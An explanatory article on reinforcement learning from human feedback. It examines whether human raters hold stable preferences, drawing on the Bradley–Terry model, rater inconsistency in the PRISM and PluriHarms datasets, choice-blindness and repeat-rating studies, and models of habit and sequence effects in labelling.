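# Habit, anchoring and social influence in human feedback for AI

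## How human ratings train AI systems and what the usual model assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage it can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant, and part of that training uses judgments from raters, people whom a company pays or asks to evaluate AI outputs.

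The mathematics of RLHF treats each judgment as a noisy measurement of the rater's stable preference. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that behavioural scientists have for some sixty years documented people answering questions on which they hold no opinion and making up preferences as they go. If raters do the same, a model trained on their ratings learns something other than what people want.

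### Who rates, and what they see

Many raters find the work through data platforms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, such workers choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack the model to find its weak points. OpenAI and Google also have their own raters, as Schwartz reported in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026). Specialists now do this work too, and in October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that also includes underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees and people who rate on the side of a full-time job. Ordinary users rate as well when they choose the better of two chatbot replies or press the thumbs-up button under an answer.

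In the standard task, a rater reads a conversation, sees two possible replies to the last message and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, shows an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale from strongly preferring reply A to strongly preferring reply B. Because the number of points is even, raters can't mark a tie. Before training, the developers reduced each rating to A or B, and that record is a preference label. The label is relative, since the rater picks the less bad reply even when both are wrong.

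Some raters score single outputs instead. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of life at the data company Mercor, describes a worker who graded real chatbot conversations on criteria such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual method in 2022. Its developers first trained the language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people, so that it would respond to a question instead of continuing it. They then collected preference labels for 33,000 prompts and used those labels to train a reward model. A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, which is higher for answers that raters are more likely to choose.

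In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model replaces the raters in this step and scores text that no rater has seen. Any quirk it learned from their labels therefore affects how it scores every answer.

Developers train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a setting called β determines the weight of the penalty. They include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what people like, and a model optimised too hard for it produces answers that score well but that people dislike.

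### Where human ratings still count

Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model. Developers therefore use language models for much of the comparison work. In mathematics and programming, they often don't need preference judgments, because a program can check an answer against a known solution or run the code.

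Work such as a financial analysis or an advertisement falls between those cases, and no automatic test exists for it. Here developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one and combines into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the judge's quality. People are often involved here too, because companies hire professionals to write the criteria.

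Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a leading model's training relies on human labels. Anthropic said in July 2026 that workers still select preferences, but it gave no quantities. Lambert writes that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for teaching a model to follow instructions. Lambert describes a mixed picture for preference labels, since academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet leading companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to build the tests and decide the right answers.

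*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a rough idea of what human preferences add to training. It trained models to write a separate rubric for each long research question. General-purpose rubrics that people had written in advance predicted human choices between reports hardly better than chance. After reinforcement learning on human preferences, the models' rubrics predicted those choices about 65% of the time. Adding a reward for quality, as rated by an AI judge, helped a little, but human preferences remained the main signal. The experiment covered only one task, and the trained models were still far from reproducing the raters' choices.

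### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning comparisons into scores requires a rule for what a comparison means. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a utility, a number standing for how much a person values it, and lets the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If A and B have equal utility, the probability of choosing A is 50%. Solving for the difference in utility gives the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. If raters choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, so A's utility exceeds B's by the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Only differences in utility matter, so adding ten to every utility does not change the probabilities.

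The model can also be tested against data. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two differences in utility add up to 2.2. Under the model, that gives A nine-to-one odds against C, so A should win 90% of the time. If raters chose A over C only 60% of the time, or preferred C, the model could not fit their choices with one utility for each answer.

Training a reward model means finding scores that fit the labels under this rule. For each label, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice under those scores. With A ahead by 1.1, the loss is about 0.29 when a rater picks A and 1.39 when a rater picks B. If three quarters of a large set of labels favour A, the average loss is lowest when A leads by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. So a reward model with enough data and capacity reproduces the rate at which raters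 chose A, whatever made them choose it. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the labelled pairs, uses the same rule.

Random utility theory is the usual explanation for the percentages. It assumes that at each choice, a rater's utility for an answer is a fixed part plus a random disturbance, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and share a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly.

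A rate of 75% can describe two different situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat it as a fact about a population, from which each label is a random draw. Three quarters of the raters might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a single rater who picks A in 75% of contexts, and they accept that this can be a real but weak preference, fit for training. If all raters are like this one, everyone might be wavering. The reward model learns the same gap of 1.1 between A and B in both cases.

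### What has to be true

The scores mean what developers take them to mean only if four assumptions hold. First, the rater has a preference between the two replies before being asked. Second, the task measures that preference. If the developer meant "helpful" as "informative" but the rater reads it as "emotionally supportive", the rater reports a preference about something else. Third, the preference does not depend on the method or the moment, so raters reveal the same utilities whether they choose between two replies or score each separately, and whether they are in their first hour of work or their fifth. Fourth, errors are independent, so one mistaken label does not make the next more likely to be mistaken in the same direction.

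Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many rating tasks plausibly meet the usual model's assumptions, especially where one reply is clearly better. They doubt that the assumptions hold for value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or harmful, and they report systematic inconsistency in two sets of such ratings. Lambert worries that people's preferences may shift as they label one example after another, while the training procedure treats the labels as independent.

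Liu and colleagues remark that the field has mostly adopted the standard assumption without noticing. They also cite findings of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. That figure needs careful interpretation because, as they say, preference data usually have no true label. Apparent noise may be carelessness or a difference in taste.

### Random error and shared bias

Random choice is the mildest kind of rater error. Liu and colleagues propose a model in which a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. If careful raters would choose A 75% of the time and a fifth of the labels are random, the observed rate is 70%. Random labels shrink A's lead but never reverse it, as long as some labels come from careful judgment.

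Rater biases do not always average out, but they can nearly do so when raters lean in opposite directions. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known problems of preference data. Suppose that, without any length bias, reply A leads reply B by 0.4 in log-odds, so raters choose A 60% of the time. B is longer. Half the raters prefer brevity, which adds 0.8 to A's lead, and the other half prefer length, which subtracts 0.8. The first group chooses A about 77% of the time and the second about 40%, for an average of about 58%. The reward model therefore learns a lead of 0.34 instead of 0.4, a small loss. With 101 independent labels, A wins the majority about 96% of the time, and more labels raise that probability.

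Now suppose every rater prefers longer responses. The common shift of 0.8 turns A's lead of 0.4 into a deficit of 0.4, so raters choose A 40% of the time. With 101 labels, the majority now favors B about 98% of the time. Ten thousand labels would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. This is a shared bias, meaning it pushes many raters the same way, so averaging does not remove it.

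This distinction matters for a rule of thumb in Lambert's book, that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse. The rule is a practitioner's judgment, and its claim about human data holds only to the extent that raters' errors point in different directions. When raters share the same bias, careful filtering and more data will not produce the reliable signal the rule implies.

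### Measuring agreement and stability

Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same item the same label. A raw percentage can flatter. If two raters each mark 90% of replies as harmless, they will agree on 82% of them by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

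A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two raters agree on 85% of the replies, kappa is only about 0.17.

Test–retest reliability is how often a rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. It helps distinguish two situations in which raters choose the stronger reply 75% of the time. If each rater has a 75% chance of choosing it, a rater asked twice repeats the earlier choice 62.5% of the time. If three-quarters of raters always choose it and the rest never do, every rater repeats the earlier choice. Two different raters drawn at random agree 62.5% of the time in both situations, which gives a kappa of 0.25 if the stronger reply appears equally often on either side. Low agreement between raters therefore does not prove that the usual model has failed.

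High agreement between raters does not prove that their ratings capture what the developer intended. If a shared bias led raters to choose one of two responses only 5% of the time, two raters would agree about 90% of the time. Test–retest reliability has a similar limitation, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent, whatever the developer meant by the word.

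### Other accounts of a judgment

Several rival accounts describe what a rater may be doing instead of reporting a stable preference. The rater may be constructing a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, or may be giving a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it. Habit is a response that a familiar cue or the rater's own past responses trigger, without any weighing of the outcome. Anchoring pulls a judgment toward a value or suggestion that the rater saw beforehand. Conformity moves a judgment toward what other people think, or what the rater believes they think. Another account treats rating as a social practice, a shared, learned way of doing an activity, in which a label shows what the rater has learned to count as rating properly.

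## Whether raters have a preference before they are asked

The usual model assumes that a rater already prefers one reply before anyone asks. Research on opinion surveys and gambling choices cast doubt on this decades before AI developers began collecting ratings. Several 2026 studies looked for similar evidence in people who judge AI outputs, and their results are more mixed than their abstracts suggest.

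### Answers with no opinion behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave when asked the same political questions on different occasions. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated. Converse concluded in 1964 that many respondents had answered without having a stable opinion, and such answers are called non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues add findings from later survey work that people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered. A rater who has to mark one of two replies as better is in much the same position as a survey respondent who can't answer "I don't know".

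### Preferences made up while answering

The classic evidence for constructed preferences is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose, using invented amounts, that bet A gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and bet B gives a 20% chance of winning $50. Many people who choose A over B still put a higher price on B. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize.

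No fixed pair of utilities fits both answers, because the person chose A over B but set a higher price on B. Random errors do not explain the pattern either, because they would produce reversals in both directions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found mostly reversals in this direction.

In a 1995 review, Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options and build one from the considerations that seem relevant at the time. The resulting preference still reflects what they value. Someone who chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one cares about winning, but has no fixed rate for trading chance against prize size. A rater who values both brevity and detail could likewise choose the shorter of two replies when comparing them side by side, but give the longer one a higher score when rating each alone.

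### Four reasons for a changed answer

A rater who contradicts an earlier answer may have had no opinion, or may have built a new preference from different cues. More ordinary explanations are that the rater has a real but weak preference, or wasn't paying attention. In principle, researchers can tell these apart by asking again under different conditions.

| Behind the answer | Same item, same setting | Same meaning, new wording or setting | Items with an obvious answer |
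|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Changes about as often as coin tosses would | Changes about as often as coin tosses would | Usually right |
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable | Shifts, often the same way for many raters | Usually right |
| Weak but real preference | Sometimes changes, but leans one way | Leans the same way | Usually right |
| Inattention | Changes at random | Changes at random | Often wrong |

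Ghafouri and colleagues concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical behaviour. They distinguish the two by judging whether the content gives anyone a reason to care.

Asking raters how sure they are does not settle whether they have a preference, because a rater who reports being unsure may be in doubt or may just have hurried. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared pairs of videos, and the researchers kept only the high-confidence answers. In the researchers' experience with online platforms such as Prolific, which supplies paid participants for studies, a low-confidence answer frequently means that the participant was rushing or had lost interest.

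### Inconsistent scores in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. The first, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants scored replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are on a scale from 0 to 100.

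Ghafouri and colleagues used an automatic measure of text similarity to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

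Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 and 15. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the constructed preferences involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. They attributed four more cases to confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's question, and judged the last to be a real but unsettled view.

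PluriHarms looked for sensitivity to wording in raters' scores. Two of its prompts ask for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One mentions overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the other mentions manipulating boron levels to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

### What the inconsistency rates count

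These examples are real, but the rates do not measure how often people change their minds about the same text. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater had scored two different texts, so the different scores may have been correct.

The PRISM figures are also inconsistent with one another. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold and find 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, without explaining why the pool is so much larger than 683. The median rater's 56% and the reported average gap of 23.7 points between scores both fit this larger pool. If only 20% of pairs were 15 or more points apart, those pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to produce that gap, whereas the 44 identical cases differ by 35. The 55% rate stays about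 the same whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. Since PRISM participants saw up to four replies to each opening prompt, many of these pairs may be different replies to one prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

The 44 identical cases avoid that problem, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because their scores were at least 15 points apart. They acknowledge that the sample gives no base rate, and they do not report how many identical items received similar scores, so readers cannot tell what share of the repeats the 44 cases make up.

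The scores may also have differed between occasions because PRISM participants rated each reply next to others, and a plain greeting may look poor beside a warmer one. Participants also could not match an earlier score exactly, because they never saw a number. Kirk and colleagues hid the number to avoid anchoring, and they accept that a slider adds some noise within each person's ratings. A participant who thought the greeting adequate could have put the slider at 50 one time and at 100 another, though the score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

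Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the type of content strongly predicts the classification, with all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges classified as non-attitudes. But this link largely follows from their method, because they decided what counted as a non-attitude using the type of content and their own view of whether anyone could plausibly care about it.

PluriHarms has a different weakness, because its 36% inconsistency rate counts some correct ratings as inconsistent. All 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is supposed to be more harmful, for instance because it asks for more graphic detail. The rate still counts any gap of 15 points as inconsistent. By the classification in the paper's appendix, the rater had correctly scored the worse prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

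The other three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent in meaning, are a better test. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording pushed raters in a common direction. That is a shared bias if the prompts really are equivalent, but a layperson might reasonably think they aren't, since "maximise power" sounds more like engineering than sabotage.

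### Does filtering out inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. This claim depends on a measure they call the inconsistency ratio. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

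The ratio is calculated without repeated items. Suppose a theme has five prompts that run from mild to severe. One rater scores all five at 100, while another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and would give the same scores a week later. If their scores on other themes are equally spread out, the second rater gets a much higher ratio despite being reliable and arguably more discerning.

This matters for the finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient, which is based on a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's ratio and average harm score. A rater whose scores on a theme are all close to 100 has little room to vary, so harsh raters could look consistent even if nobody ever wavered. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects for this when someone scores everything near 100, but not when they do so only on certain themes.

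The average scores of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half differ by 13.19 points. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

The appendices do not show how the 18.6% was calculated. They describe a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together, these flips roughly match the published share if the dataset has 150 prompts. In that case, filtering for consistency flipped about 11% of verdicts, and the rest of the 18.6% came from keeping the less consistent half. Dropping a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report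 how many.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that most raters had a ratio below 1, meaning that their scores within a theme were steadier than random grouping would produce. This suggests that these raters had at least some structured view. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested explained very little of the ratio, so a company could not use such traits to screen raters in advance.

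### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) approaches the question through choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In the original choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them compare 20 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one reply alone and asked the participant to explain why it was better. Four times per person, this was the rejected reply, labeled as the participant's selection. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and either didn't notice or didn't mention the other 91%. Of the 50 people, 39 objected to none. One participant had picked a reply that connected the name "morning star"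 for Lucifer with the planet Venus. Shown the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the participant had chosen, so the experiment changed no preference. The 91% is how often people let a false record of their choice stand. Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether silent participants had noticed the swap, because rating platforms collect only the label, which would be corrupted either way. That would be true if a platform stored the swapped reply as the rater's choice, but ordinary platforms do not swap replies. In separate experiments, Wu corrupted labels on purpose to see how reward models respond, but those address a different question.

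The written explanations suggest that many participants remembered what they had liked. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the explanation drew on the reply the participant had originally chosen, although the other reply was on the screen. Another 42 explanations drew on the reply on the screen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have taken it for a technical fault and carried on because they were there to finish a paid task.

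Wu did not ask anyone to choose between the same two replies again and lists this as future work. The experiment is better evidence against trusting written explanations, because in about a fifth of the swaps people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu also cites earlier studies in which people who accepted a false record of their choice later chose in line with it. This effect could matter wherever an interface shows raters their previous answers.

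### What happens when raters see the same item again

The direct test is to repeat an item and hide the earlier answer. Few studies of AI ratings do this, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and one reply drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged a total of 75 comparisons again. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first rated it "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had rated it "slightly better".

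The overall figure is clearly better than chance, but 17 out of 29 is not clearly better. The measure is also strict, because it counts a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a change. In response, the researchers tested their models only on the comparisons with a strong preference.

Raters were more consistent in other repeat tests. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers, which language models use heavily. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. One gave the same label to 61 of the 80 (76%) and the other to 67 (84%).

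These figures somewhat overstate the raters' consistency, because both found most uses legitimate. The two raters gave the same label 73.6% of the time, but their kappa of 0.18 implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement. Still, each rater was more consistent with themselves about which uses were annoying than with the other rater, which suggests differing tastes more than a lack of preference. Both were experienced reviewers with a strong interest in the subject, unlike most people who rate chatbot replies for pay.

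Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of AI replies were on a five-point scale. On 24 repeats per question, with the two replies in reverse order, the raters gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score moved by more than one point, but that is a lenient standard, since two different raters came within a point of each other in roughly 80% of comparisons. Different raters agreed least about meaning, the question on which individuals most often repeated their exact score. With so few repeats this may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people interpreted "similar in meaning" differently and each kept to one interpretation. However, these were judgments of similarity, which a rater can make without preferring either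 reply.

### From a changed answer to no preference

The argument that an inconsistent rater has no preference depends on four claims: the rater gave different answers to the same item, the item was the same in every respect that should matter, the difference was not a slip, and a person with a real preference would have answered the same way both times.

Nobody disputes that raters sometimes change their answers, but it is less certain in PRISM and PluriHarms that they were rating the same item twice. In PRISM, the replies shown beside the item could differ, and in PluriHarms, one researcher judged which items were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the changes are not just slips, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. However, they give no figures for the attention checks, and they attribute some of the 44 cases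 to careless reading.

The last step is the weakest, because in random utility theory a person with a real preference still sometimes chooses the other way, and does so more often the weaker the preference is. People kept to their choice after three days in 68% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, that is the rate to expect if each person had an 80% chance of choosing one particular reply each time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Most developers would be willing to train on a preference of that strength.

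The 68% figure would also result if raters had fixed preferences on 36% of the items and chose at random on the other 64%, which is close to what Converse suspected about voters. More repeats do little to separate the two accounts. After four rounds, raters would have given the same answer every time on 41% of the items under the first account and 44% under the second. Inconsistency alone therefore can't show whether a preference exists.

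Ghafouri and colleagues object that random utility theory does not separate weak but real preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that follow features a model should not learn, such as wording or presentation order. In comparisons, non-attitudes are a fairly mild problem because random labels only dilute the signal. Answers that follow the wording are worse because they can move the average, as may have happened with the reactor prompts. To find them, a developer has to change the wording or order and check whether the average moves. Repeating the identical item would miss them, since a rater who reacts to the same wording in the same way will look stable.

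### Which ratings look stable

Ratings seem most dependable when one reply is clearly better. The repeats after three days support this, although with so few cases the gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance. Raters also tend to agree with themselves on plainly harmless requests. In PluriHarms, 89% of raters gave two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives scores within 15 points of each other.

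Ratings seem less stable for technical requests. For both the reactor prompts and the app prompts, between a fifth and a quarter of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people who lack the expertise to judge the danger may react to alarming words. Raters are also inconsistent about replies that are good in one way and bad in another. One participant asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on writing a cookbook, and scored the reply 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The score for a greeting on a 100-point scale is probably the least stable of all, but this matters little because almost any polite greeting will do.

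There is little direct evidence on whether raters have settled preferences about political and moral questions, where lacking them would matter most. Only four of the 44 PRISM cases involve contested values, and no PluriHarms rater saw the same prompt twice. The argument that raters lack such preferences still relies largely on what Converse and later survey researchers found about voters.

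## Habit in raters' judgments

A rater who gives the same answer every time may hold a firm preference or may be acting out of habit. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by repeating the item, because both produce the same label again. Psychologists distinguish them by changing what the response leads to and watching whether the person adjusts.

### What counts as a habit

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, use "habit" to mean a learned disposition to repeat a past response, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything a person does often. Features of the setting that have regularly accompanied the response come to trigger it, even without a goal. Someone may at first buy a newspaper with their morning coffee because they want the news, but after enough mornings, the sight of the barista is enough to prompt the purchase. The preceding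 action can also be a trigger, so one click by a rater could in principle cue the next.

Habits in this sense form slowly, and a few exceptions do not undo them. They also depend on the setting. Wood and Neal describe a study of students who moved to a new university. Habits such as reading the newspaper broke down when the move changed their usual setting, and the students' goals did not explain the disruption.

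Researchers disagree about whether habits need rewards. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which people repeat actions that were rewarded. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, he also proposed a less famous law of exercise, under which people repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig revived this idea in "Habits without values", and Miller, Ludvig and colleagues discuss it further in a book chapter.

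In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people chose an option separately from how much the option was worth. Choosing an option more often in training strengthened the habit of choosing it later, and the results suggest that habits can form without external reward. If so, a rater who never learns whether a label was right could still form a habit.

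### The outcome test

The standard test for habit comes from animal research. A rat learns that pressing a bar produces food pellets. Experimenters then make the pellets worthless to the rat by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a toxin. A rat with little training soon stops pressing, but one with a lot of training continues for a while. The experimenters call this continued pressing a habit because the rat no longer has any use for the food.

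The test has proved hard to run on people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long training. For *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues had 107 students press keys for money on one day or on three, then told them that one of the rewards would now cost them money. Students trained for three days were no more likely to keep pressing for that reward than students trained for one. The 36 students who adjusted least also rated the devalued reward higher than the others did, and some of them had probably misunderstood the change and were still trying to earn money. Anyone who runs the test therefore has to check that each person has stopped wanting the outcome.

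Nebe and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. They compared several laboratory measures of habit and found no evidence that these measure the same thing or match the habits people report in daily life. They also cite evidence that habitual responses are hard to suppress only when people answer within about 0.6 seconds. Raters nearly always have longer, so they have time to override a habit, though they may not use it.

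Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) analysed action slips, in which people do the usual thing by mistake, and found that habitual responses become active whatever the person's goals are. Some psychologists suspect that every supposed habit serves a hidden goal, but Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that nobody could refute this claim, since one can always suppose a goal. In rating, though, the hidden goal is often easy to identify. For example, a rater who keeps clicking the same button to finish sooner is taking a shortcut to save effort.

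### Fatigue, skill, shortcuts and taste

Raters who judge answers to health questions might spend months choosing the reply that tells the user to see a doctor. If the developer then decides that this advice is often unnecessary and changes the instructions, one of the raters might keep choosing replies that include it.

If this is a habit, the rater understands and accepts the new rule but still picks the old kind of reply, perhaps noticing the mistake a moment later. A rater who likes such advice believes it improves the reply. That rater can follow the new rule when asked to, but will return to the old choices when asked for a personal opinion. A rater using a shortcut looks for the advice because that is quicker than checking the medical content, and will stop once this no longer works, for instance because the company starts to catch the errors.

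Fatigue builds up during a session and fades after a rest. It makes labels less careful in general, although a tired rater may also fall back on habits and shortcuts. Skilled raters, like raters acting from habit, answer quickly and with little effort, but they get the answers right and adjust when the criteria change.

### A model of repeated choices

Habit can be added to the Bradley–Terry model with one extra term, a running record of past choices called a choice trace. For a rater who picks between a reply on the left and a reply on the right:

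log-odds of choosing left = (u_left − u_right) + w × trace

new trace = (1 − r) × old trace + r × last choice

The last choice counts as +1 for left and −1 for right. The weight w determines how strongly past choices affect the current one, and r determines how quickly the trace changes. The trace moves toward whatever the rater chose, whether or not the choice was good. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* fits a model of this kind to bats' choices.

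Suppose r is 0.1 and w is 0.8, and the rater has just chosen left 20 times in a row. The trace, which began at zero, is now 0.88 and adds 0.70 to the log-odds of choosing left. Between two equally good replies, the rater picks the left one 67% of the time. If the right-hand reply is better by 0.4, the rater still picks the left one about 58% of the time. Choosing the right-hand reply once lowers the trace only to 0.69, which fits Wood and Neal's point that a few exceptions do not undo a habit.

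A negative w makes the rater alternate. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* combines a fast trace that produces short-term alternation with a slow trace that produces long-term repetition. A rater could likewise often switch sides from one item to the next and still choose the left more often over an afternoon.

The model describes repetition without explaining it. When similar items follow one another, a rater's last choice will predict the next one because the same kind of reply deserves to win again. To isolate the effect of past choices, researchers need a separate estimate of which reply should win on each item. Even then, the effect could come from a shortcut as easily as from a habit, because the model doesn't include a change in the choice's outcome.

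### What random order removes

Developers can randomise which reply appears on the left to protect against raters' habit of choosing one side. The habit then helps each reply about half the time and nearly cancels out. If reply A leads reply B by 0.4 and every rater has a habit worth 0.7 in favour of the left, raters choose A 59% of the time, compared with 60% without the habit.

Random order does not remove the effect of a habit tied to a feature of the reply. Suppose the trace records whether the rater's recent choices advised seeing a doctor, and only B gives that advice. The habit now takes 0.7 away from A wherever A appears, and every rater with the habit chooses A only 43% of the time. Shuffling the items does not change which reply contains the advice or how often the rater has chosen such replies. If many raters have done the same work under the same instructions, they may all have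 learned this habit, which would make it a shared bias.

Random ordering only partly removes the effect of habit on labels for single items. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, no item follows the same neighbour for every rater. But the labels still lean toward the one that the rater uses most. If 90% of the items are harmless, a habit of repeating labels favours "harmless" in any order.

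Giving all raters the same order is riskier, even if that order is random. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the most influential model for combining labels, which dates from the 1970s and assumes that raters' errors on an item are independent given the item's true label. If every rater has just seen the same terrible item, they may all rate the next one too generously, and their errors will then be correlated.

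### Sequence effects in crowd labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects in existing datasets. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label, adjusting for the correct answer and, in true-or-false tasks, for how often the worker answered "true" overall. Their method amounts to a choice trace that includes only the last choice.

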